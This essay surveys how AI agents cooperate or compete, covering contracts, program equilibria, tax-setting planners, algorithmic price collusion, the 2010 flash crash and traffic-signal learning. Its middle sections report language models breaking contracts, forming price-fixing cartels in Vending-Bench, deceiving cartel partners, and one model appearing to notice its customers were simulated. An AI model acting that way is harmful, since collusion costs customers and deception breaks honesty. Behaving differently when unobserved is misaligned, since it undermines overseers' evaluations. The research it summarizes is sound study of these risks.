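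The two traffic firms with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 could sign a contract under which a firm that releases its traffic pays the other 2.5 points. If both release, the payments cancel.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A releases** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now better for each firm whatever the other does. Any payment above 2 has this effect, because a firm gains 2 by releasing when the other holds back. A fine above 2 paid to the city would work too. A charge of 3 would equal the whole harm to the other firm, so it corresponds to a concern weight of 1. Selfish firms will sign, since they expect 3 points each with the contract and 1 without it.

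Christoffersen and colleagues proved that in games where agents observe everything and can write sufficiently detailed contracts, they achieve the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium that does not rely on empty threats. The proof depends on the self-interest of the agent that proposes the contract. The others will reject any contract that leaves them with less than they would get without one, and the proposer keeps the rest, so it does best by making the total as large as possible.

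This also means the proposer takes the entire gain. In the traffic example, it could demand a signing fee of 2 points, leaving itself with 5 and its partner with 1, the same as the partner would get with no contract. The researchers acknowledge that this is unfair and that limiting the transfers may reduce the total. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve the problem, because the best total is then no longer guaranteed.

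In one of their experiments, an ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while a car loses only 1. The ambulance can offer a contract that pays each car behind it at the merge according to how far back the car is, and any car still ahead has to pay the ambulance. Agents with this contract did far better than selfish agents trained without one, and about as well as a single controller running every vehicle. The cars can also tell from the size of the offer how urgent the ambulance's trip is. Considerate agents that judge others by their own preferences would miss that urgency. However, the contract makes the ambulance pay for the right of way, which it already has under traffic law.

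Payment without commitment achieved much less. Under a scheme called gifting, agents can give away some of their reward at any time but cannot commit to doing so in advance. A selfish agent that has already received help has no reason to pay for it, and the others learn not to expect payment. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. Contracts solve this commitment problem, as guilt does in the trust game, but without requiring anyone to detect a sincere emotion.

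Agents had difficulty learning to use contracts in the more complex games. In Clean Up with four or eight agents, standard learners often failed to find good contracts. The researchers got better results by first training agents under randomly chosen contracts, so they learned what each was worth, and then letting them propose and accept contracts themselves.

Contracts serve the people who sign them, and those people may gain at others' expense. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers whose promises to match competitors' prices can make the monopoly price the best choice for all of them.

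### Payments that follow changing rewards

A fixed payment can become too small. If rising demand doubled all the payoffs in the traffic example, a firm would gain 4 points by releasing its traffic, and a payment of 2.5 would no longer deter it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called DRIVE in which payments adjust automatically.

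An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that figure from its own recent average and returns the difference. The method adds the lowest difference to the first agent's reward, and the neighbour's own reward changes by the opposite amount. Suppose firm A keeps releasing traffic while firm B holds back. A reports a reward of 5 and B's average is 0, so the difference is −5. A's reward falls to 0 and B's rises to 5. A now gets what B would have got, so it has no reason to exploit B. If both cooperate, the difference is zero and neither reward changes.

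Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in coin-collecting games with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. When rewards stayed the same, an older method with fixed payments of 1 point did about as well. When rewards grew, shrank or jumped during training, DRIVE's agents kept cooperating, while cooperation under the older method fell in all but one case. Cooperation under DRIVE weakened only when rewards came close to zero, and then recovered.

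DRIVE depends on honest reports. A neighbour that exaggerates its losses can penalise an innocent agent. If every agent stops taking part, the original dilemma returns. Firms could not rely on DRIVE unless something outside it made their rivals' agents report honestly and keep taking part.

### Programs that read each other

Firms could do without payments if each could read the other's software before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who submit programs that choose for them, where each program can compare its own text with the other's. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 3 points. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to change. This works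 even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, where tit-for-tat has no earlier move to copy.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support, as an equilibrium, any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its score. In the traffic game, that minimum is 1 point. Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so does B always holding back while A releases half the time, which gives A an average of 4 points and B 1.5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Readable code makes cooperation possible, but the firms still have to settle on cooperating and decide how to divide the benefit.

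The identical-text rule is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect. Two companies would almost never write exactly the same code.

A more robust program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is puzzling that two copies of this program cooperate, since each seems to need a proof of its own cooperation first. The puzzle is resolved by Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had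 a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. A version of the theorem for limited proof lengths then shows that such a proof exists, provided the programs search far enough.

Programs can also run each other instead of proving things about each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs treat two opponents alike if they behave alike, so a stray comment in an opponent's code does no harm. Two programs that simulate each other could keep doing so forever. One solution is for each program to cooperate without running the other in a small, randomly chosen share of cases, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops.

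Rivals may be willing to reveal only part of their software. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a belief, which could be uncertain, about which program it faced. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, greater transparency meant that more cooperation could be stable and that more emerged when successful programs spread.

Language models make the idea more practical because they can read and write such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code. Another model, Kimi K2, then wrote strategies for games in which it could see its opponent's previous program. In simulated evolution,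 populations of agents instructed to cooperate were stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but so were populations instructed to deceive. In a coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

Most AI managers are neural networks whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading their code. A firm could instead publish a short program that controls only the matter in dispute, such as when to hold traffic at a boundary. Its rival would still need assurance that the published program was the one running.

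### What language models do with contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation among six language models, each told to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas. The table shows their average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column gives the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn most.

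| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners with visible records | 0.23 to 0.32 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator is a third party that makes decisions for every player who lets it, following a plan announced in advance. A navigation service that drivers trust to choose their routes could be a mediator. Models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them, and one good proposal was often enough for everyone. Competition made cooperation more common when mediators or contracts were available, but eliminated the few cooperators when they were not. This is good evidence for the fourth view, but the experiment carried out every contract automatically, so no model could break one.

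In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol play a customer or a supplier. The two sides negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over eleven simulated weeks, with no penalty for breach beyond what the other side might do in response. When paired with a partner that kept its word as long as they did, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the breaches.

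Telling the models not to breach first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 3% and 13%. It also reduced their earnings, and the supplier earned much less than an ideal agent that keeps its contracts. An owner interested only in profit would therefore have a reason to leave out such instructions, and someone else would have to enforce the contract.

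Software can help enforce agreements. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of older or smaller models cross a board of coloured squares, where each player lacked some of the chips it needed. Without contracts, models broke 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a contract that a program carried out. Both succeeded in only 46% of games when another model interpreted an agreement written in ordinary language.

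The written agreements failed mainly because they were incomplete. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares a game, but the two players together needed help with four. Models with a written agreement made fewer extra deals to close the gap, often because they treated the agreement as sufficient. Wyse and colleagues found that on boards where only one player needed help, contracts raised that player's average reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In theory, a proposer can take the whole gain, but these models did not use their bargaining power that well.

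Sajja and colleagues found that their models rarely included contract terms for spoiled ingredients or short deliveries unless prompted. In one setting with very uncertain supplies, only three of nine pairings produced contracts that left both sides better off on average. Prompting led the models to add more of these terms but did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil.

No contract can list every contingency, so considerate agents have an advantage when something unlisted happens. A delivery fleet that values others' time may clear a street for a fire engine even if no contract mentions fire engines. Defenders of the fourth view can answer that human law has the same problem and fills the gaps with general duties and courts. That is a reasonable answer, but it gives up some of the precision that made rules attractive, because someone has to judge what the agents should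 have done.

### An AI that sets the rules

An AI can also choose the charges. *The AI Economist* (2020) introduced the best-known example, in which one learning problem is nested inside another. Simulated workers learn how much to work and earn under a given tax system, and a planner learns a tax schedule that maximises a measure of social welfare. The planner uses only what it can observe, which excludes the workers' skills. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) describes how the planner sets a rate for each income bracket at the start of a tax period and cannot change the rates until the next period.

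Training is unstable because the workers and the planner keep adapting to each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the researchers dealt with this by letting workers adapt to random taxes before introducing the planner. In a simple economy, the planner arrived at the same taxes as economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which gives the best schedule in that case. A later paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (2021), reports that in more complex economies the planner balanced equality and productivity better than the alternatives tested, even though workers learned to game the tax system.

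Language models have since taken over the planner's role in some simulations. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model reads summary statistics, proposes changes to a tax schedule based on current US brackets, and waits a simulated year for workers to respond. Its schedules reached about the same welfare as the Saez benchmark. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner increased equality without much loss of productivity. The simulated people in these studies can respond to a tax only in ways the designers included, while real taxpayers have other options, such as emigrating or hiring an accountant.

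A planner also needs a goal, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the ranking of tax policies depends on the welfare measure chosen. A measure that adds up everyone's welfare and one that gives priority to the poorest can favour different tax schedules. Under the fourth view, then, the agents that pay the charges do not need to care about others, but whoever sets the charges still does.

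The rule-setter may be selfish too. Suppose a company owns the short road in Pigou's example and sets the toll to maximize revenue. A toll worth *t* minutes leaves a share 1 − *t*/60 of drivers on that road, so revenue is highest at a toll of 30 minutes, which is also the best toll for traffic as a whole. The company keeps the entire gain, but it can't make drivers worse off because they can take the long road for free. If it owned both roads, nothing in the example would limit what it could charge.

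Defenders of the fourth view reply that a single rule-setter's goals are easier to check than those of thousands of private agents. The tax schedule in *The AI Economist* applies the same rates to everyone and fits on one page. *LLM Economist* proposes testing such policies in simulation before anyone adopts them. These checks can reveal a bad rule, but citizens also need the power to replace it.

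## Fifth view: agents in a market should compete, not cooperate

Supporters of the first four views disagree about how to make AI managers cooperate, and they mostly judge the result by what the managers earn. But in a market, customers have the most to lose from cooperation, and they are not players in the game. Supporters of the fifth view therefore want pricing and trading programs to compete, and they regard a program that is considerate towards its rivals as a danger to customers.

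### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each decides how many units to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If one seller makes 4 units, the other earns *q* × (8 − *q*) by making *q* units, and earns the most when *q* is also 4. Selfish sellers therefore make 4 units each, sell at a price of 4 and earn 16 each.

Buyers gain as well, because many of them would have paid more than 4. Their surplus is the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay. With this demand, it equals half the square of total output, so here the surplus is 32.

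If each seller has a concern weight *w* towards the other, each makes 12 / (3 + *w*) units. If each also applies that weight to the buyers' surplus, each makes 12 / (3 − *w*) units.

| Whom each seller counts besides itself | Output each | Price | Profit each | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| The other seller, *w* = 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 58.8 |
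| The other seller, *w* = 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| The other seller and the buyers, *w* = 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 46.1 | 69.1 |
| The other seller and the buyers, *w* = 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| The other seller, with hostility, *w* = −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

When the sellers value each other fully (*w* = 1) but give buyers no weight, they gain 4 between them and buyers lose 14. A single company that owned both firms would choose the same price of 6, so empathy only between sellers has the same effect as a cartel. Giving weight to buyers as well lowers the price, but a seller that fully values its rival has to give buyers a weight of 0.5 just to bring it back to 4.

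Sellers that want to hurt each other serve buyers just as well as sellers that care fully about everyone, so supporters of competition don't worry much about motives. The price of zero is best only because production is free. If each unit cost 2 to make, the ideal price would be 2, and the sellers would have nothing left to pay for premises or research.

A defender of the second view can accept all this and reply that sellers should include their buyers' gains in what they try to maximize. The arithmetic is correct, but a pricing program has data only on what buyers paid, not on the most they would have paid, so it would have to estimate their surplus. Few owners would want the program to give away their profits, either.

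### How punishment replaces agreement

Selfishness alone does not guarantee competition. Suppose each of two sellers can make either 3 or 4 units a month. If both make 3, they earn 18 each. If one makes 4 while the other makes 3, the price falls to 5, and the first earns 20 while the second earns 15. If both make 4, they earn 16 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they compete for only one month, both make 4.

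Over many months, a seller can respond to its rival's extra output by making 4 units for the next two months and then returning to 3. The rival gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two months. It does better by keeping to 3 if γ + γ² exceeds 1, where γ is the discount factor, which means γ must be above about 0.62. The sellers don't have to speak to each other, because each need only learn that a price cut is soon followed by lower profits. Economists call this tacit collusion.

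Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would find such a scheme by trial and error. The programs sold similar but not identical products, each costing 1 to make. They used Q-learning, storing their estimates of future reward in a table. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

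The researchers measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn what they would by competing in a one-off game and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist would. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

| Market in Calvano and colleagues | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Two sellers, demand varying at random | 70% to 80% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
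| One seller entering and leaving at random | below 60% |
| Two sellers with little regard for the future (γ = 0.35) | 16% |

Sellers in the worked example would capture 85% of the extra profit, the first figure above, if they valued each other at about *w* = 0.54 on the scale of concern, whereas these programs had a weight of zero.

High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price in the next period. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival's price dropped about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the original cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lowered the discounted profits of the program that made it, typically by 3% to 4%.

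Programs that had no memory, and so could not punish rivals, charged almost competitive prices. Programs that gave little weight to future profits did too. This is good evidence that punishment kept prices up. None of the programs used the grim trigger, a strategy under which a single experimental price cut would have started a lasting price war.

### Petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because firms rarely disclose their software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how those stations set prices. Adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

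Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain the pattern, since it would also benefit a station without competitors. The pattern is consistent with the programs having learned to stop undercutting each other. But the researchers could not look inside the software, so they could not test for punishment as Calvano and colleagues did.

### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models in nearly the same market. Two copies of GPT-4 each set a price in every period, saw both prices and their own sales, and wrote notes for their next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

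The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times for 300 periods. One set repeatedly told the model not to undermine profitability. The other stated that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the maximum. A shop owner could easily write the first set without intending to fix prices.

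Concern about price wars was part of the reason for the high prices. When Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early period and replaced a model's notes with a sentence warning against a price war, the model set substantially higher prices. Such concern can therefore raise prices, but it is unclear how much it did so in the original runs, where only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars. The models also responded to each other's price cuts with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, much as the Q-learning programs had.

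*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) suggests that more capable models tacitly keep prices high instead of undercutting each other. In this experiment, people and language models chose from the same menu of pricing rules and could revise their choice after each repeated game. Llama, a fast and cheap model, reached lower prices than people did in the basic version of the experiment. More advanced models reached higher prices than most of the human groups, and GLM-5 with step-by-step reasoning switched on reached the highest prices of all.

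Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up what they sell. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to produce, and they split the market between them. Each seller can then act as a monopolist over its own share.

Established collusion may be hard to break up. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) let pairs of sellers run by GPT-6-Luna play for 30 periods in the market Fish and colleagues had used, then replaced one or both with a fresh copy of the model. The new sellers opened near the price ceiling given in their instructions, which was above the monopoly price. Replacing a seller therefore ended the collusion by raising prices further.

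That result also suggests another explanation for some of the earlier results. A model that starts near a ceiling and lowers its price cautiously will charge too much for a while, even if the risk of retaliation plays no part in its pricing. The 300 periods in the GPT-4 experiment gave the models more time to lower their prices, but in a short experiment, high prices alone are weak evidence of collusion.

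### Simulated vending businesses

The sellers in these experiments could not talk to one another. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a simulation in which they can. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the basic task, in which a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. One version of the Arena's instructions threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to Anthropic's safety documentation, as quoted on a page called *Andon Labs*.

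Models have formed cartels in several rounds of this test. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5 proposed price-fixing across five Arena runs. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

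Part of the difference is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, but each of its messages was also more than twice as likely to be about coordination. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both of the others.

Fable 5 could state the rule it was breaking. In one run, it rejected price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also showed signs of recognizing that the customers were simulated, so it might behave differently with real ones. Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it did so less than previous models.

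The models' cartels often broke down. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a later round, in which all the competitors were buying drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered its margin on each bottle by about 1.5%, from 65 cents to 64, but won it every customer who compared prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi K3.

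Buyers benefit when sellers break a price truce. In the third view, guilt is useful because it keeps an agent to its promises, but a vending program that felt guilty about undercutting its partners would have kept the drinks at $2.15, as would binding contracts between the sellers.

### Long training, few sellers, similar programs

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that their programs learned slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Prices began to rise well before that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But coordination learned against one opponent does not transfer directly to another. When the researchers gave trained programs new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

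This objection largely does not apply to language models, which need no special training and reached high prices within 300 periods. Fish and colleagues note that firms have begun to use such tools, including the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

The number of sellers matters more. Undercutting is more tempting when there are more sellers, because a seller that cuts its price can take customers from more rivals. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that prices in its illustrative runs stabilised by period 196 with three language-model sellers and by period 531 with four. With five, prices had not stabilised after 1,000 periods, and the models' written reasoning put more emphasis on the risk of being undercut. This supports the traditional remedy of keeping many independent firms in a market.

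Having more sellers does not always lead to competition, however, because sellers compete only if a lower price can win them business from the others. In another experiment in *Sticky Collusion*, five buyers and five sellers traded in an auction, and the sellers could chat with one another. All five sellers asked the same price every hour. When the researchers wiped the sellers' memories and deleted their chat, the sellers read the public record of past trades and kept asking the old price. Each seller had only one lot to sell an hour, so undercutting the others would not have brought any extra sales.

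Similar programs may also coordinate more easily than different ones, as Calvano and colleagues suggested. But Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when the two firms used different kinds of pricing program, and when both used the newer GPT-5.2. The vending tests are less clear. Models from different companies formed cartels, but a single firm that used GPT-5.5 could have undermined one by refusing to join. A market in which most sellers rent the same model would lose the protection that such a firm provides.

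### Collusion without an agreement

The same concern arises in finance. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators with private information about an asset's value. Yang (2025), a discussant of the paper, describes them as independent Q-learning programs in a repeated version of a standard trading game. A large order moves the price towards the asset's value, which reduces all the informed traders' profit on every further unit, so each earns more when the others trade less.

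The programs sustained profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. In some conditions, they did this through the threat of retaliation, trading aggressively after a price movement that suggested one of them had stopped cooperating. In others, the high profits came from a shared bias in how the programs learned. This harms other investors, who trade at prices that reflect less of what is known.

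Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and that the researchers themselves deny there was one. This is a reasonable point about ordinary English and about blame. But economists use the word for a scheme of reward and punishment that keeps prices above the competitive level, whether or not anyone intends it, and investors lose the same amount whatever it is called. Brown's criticism is stronger for the cases where a learning bias produced the outcome, because those traders were not deterring anyone.

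Competition law is closer to Brown's definition. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and European Union law covers agreements and "concerted practices". A firm that expects its rivals to charge a high price can do the same without breaking either law. Authorities and courts therefore judge pricing software mostly by what people did with it.

Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement between people is illegal. In 2015, a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty in the United States after agreeing with rivals to coordinate prices through their algorithms.

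Competitors that license the same software are a harder case. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing program. The hotels remained free to ignore its recommendations, and the customers who sued no longer argued on appeal that the hotels had agreed with one another. Pooling rivals' private data is riskier. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed in a proposed settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025 to stop basing those recommendations on competitors' current confidential data. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its prices.

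Programs that learn separately to punish price cuts fall largely outside these rules, since no one can point to an agreement. Calvano and colleagues say that the law tolerates tacit collusion partly because it is so hard for people to achieve, and that programs may weaken this justification. Officials have begun to hold owners more responsible. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His speech described the precautions the department expects companies to take, but it did not create a new offence.

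Software is easier to investigate than a sales manager in one respect, because investigators can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, for example by cutting a rival's price and watching for punishment. This test would be less conclusive for language models, because a small change in their instructions can alter their prices so much. An investigator would need the exact instructions and notes the firm had used.

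The fourth view's suggestion that rivals let each other read their code looks risky in a market. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm's advice not to disclose pricing algorithms publicly, because regulators could treat the disclosure as communication between competitors. Traffic controllers may have good reason to publish how they will respond to each other, but sellers who publish that they will match any price cut are announcing a punishment for cutting prices.

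### When trading programs fail to coordinate

Markets can also suffer when trading programs coordinate too little. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell nearly 1,000 points and recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. The official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. MarketWatch summarized it in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

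Markets were already nervous about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The group's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the group had used people and several programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

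High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon began to sell too. With few other buyers left, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

This created a feedback loop, because the selling program sold more as volume rose, as if high volume meant the market could absorb more. With a target of 9% of volume, it would sell about 2,400 more contracts for every 27,000 traded, even though that trading had brought in almost no new buyers. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the value of waiting offers to buy dropped below 1% of its level that morning.

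An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that suspended trading after a sharp price movement, and some withdrew altogether. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with token offers that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

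In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual trades and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders' programs were quick to take the last offers at a given price just before it moved, which left slower traders with worse prices. This hardly mattered in calm conditions, but on 6 May it added to a fall already under way.

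Selfishness only partly explains the crash. Selling into a collapsing market hurts the seller too, so a program designed to serve only the seller would have slowed down if it had taken price into account. The firms that withdrew faced a situation more like the Stag Hunt, in which each could safely have kept trading if the others stayed but had reason to leave if it expected them to go. A firm that cared about the others still would not have known what they were about to do.

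Regulators responded by coordinating the pauses. Under a trial scheme that began in June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped everywhere for five minutes if the price had moved by 10% within the previous five. Kirilenko and colleagues also prefer short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading, to taxes or limits on fast traders. They expect fast traders to pass the cost of those measures on to slower investors. After a pause, buyers and sellers return at the same moment and compete over the price, so pauses don't help sellers fix prices.

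## What selfish control costs in traffic, and what concern for others recovers

If the second view is right, traffic should flow better when each controller counts the delay it causes others. Researchers have tested this in simulated cities, for both traffic signals and the routes that self-driving cars choose, by changing the controllers' objectives while keeping the roads and demand the same. A little concern for others helped in several tests, but more of it often made traffic worse. This seems to depend mainly on what the controllers can learn.

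### What a signal observes, chooses and is rewarded for

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, trained fairly typical traffic signals. Each signal observes which of its lights is green, whether that light has been green for the minimum time, and the traffic density and queue length on every incoming lane. Every ten seconds it chooses which directions get the next green. Its reward rises with the average speed of traffic at the junction and falls with queue length, waiting time and any imbalance between incoming and outgoing traffic. Only the imbalance term depends on the roads beyond the junction, so the signal is nearly selfish.

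A signal can also do well without learning. The best-known rule for this is max-pressure, which Pravin Varaiya published in 2013. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) defines the pressure of a movement through a junction as the number of vehicles on its incoming lanes minus the number on its outgoing lanes. The signal gives the directions with the most pressure a green light for a set time, then compares the pressures again.

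| Direction | Queue at this junction | Queue on the road beyond | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| North–south | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| East–west | 8 | 1 | 7 |

A signal that served its longest queue would give north–south the green light and send those vehicles to the back of another queue. Max-pressure gives the green light to east–west, where the road beyond is nearly empty.

The rule amounts to a concern weight of 1. Suppose the cost of a queue is the square of its length, so that long queues count disproportionately. Letting one vehicle through from north to south cuts the cost at this junction by 23 (from 144 to 121) and raises it at the next by 21 (from 100 to 121). Letting one through from east to west cuts the cost here by 15 and raises it at the next junction by 3. A signal with concern weight *w* therefore compares 23 − 21*w* with 15 − 3*w*, and switches to east–west once *w* exceeds about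 0.44. At *w* = 1, the net savings are 2 and 12. The net saving at this weight is always twice the pressure minus 2, so ranking movements by saving gives the same order as ranking them by pressure.

Max-pressure signal control uses only the queues on adjoining roads, yet according to *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026), it has been proven to maximise the traffic a whole network can carry. Real roads can fill up, though, and the review lists better treatment of their limited capacity as an open problem.

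### How far a signal should look

Zhao and Li tested how many neighbours a learning signal should take into account. They simulated a Manhattan-style grid of 196 junctions and varied only which junctions' rewards each signal learned from. A reward counted in full (*w* = 1) if it came from a junction within the chosen distance and not at all (*w* = 0) if it came from further away. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

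| Rewards each signal learned from | Average wait (seconds) | Average queue |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 298 ± 47 | 6.77 ± 0.04 |
| Its own and those one step away | 276 ± 58 | 6.68 ± 0.21 |
| Its own and those up to two steps away | 259 ± 45 | 6.50 ± 0.06 |
| All 196 | 969 ± 49 | 15.62 ± 0.23 |

Signals that learned from the whole network's reward did far worse than the nearly selfish ones. They had the right goal, which was to reduce waiting across the city, but their performance stayed close to where it began. Each signal had to work out from a sum of 196 rewards whether its own last choice had been good. If the rewards fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, their sum fluctuates 14 times as much as one of them (the square root of 196), while the effect of the signal's own choice stays the same size. The signal would then need about 196 times as much experience to detect that effect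 equally well.

The differences among the three local versions are much less certain. Waits were 39 seconds shorter when signals learned from rewards up to two steps away than when they learned only from their own, but runs with identical settings differed by about that much. In another set of runs, waits averaged 301 seconds for signals that learned only from their own rewards and 286 for those that also used rewards one step away. The evidence of a benefit is slightly better for queues, which were 4% shorter with two steps than with none. That difference is larger than the spread between runs, though three runs are few.

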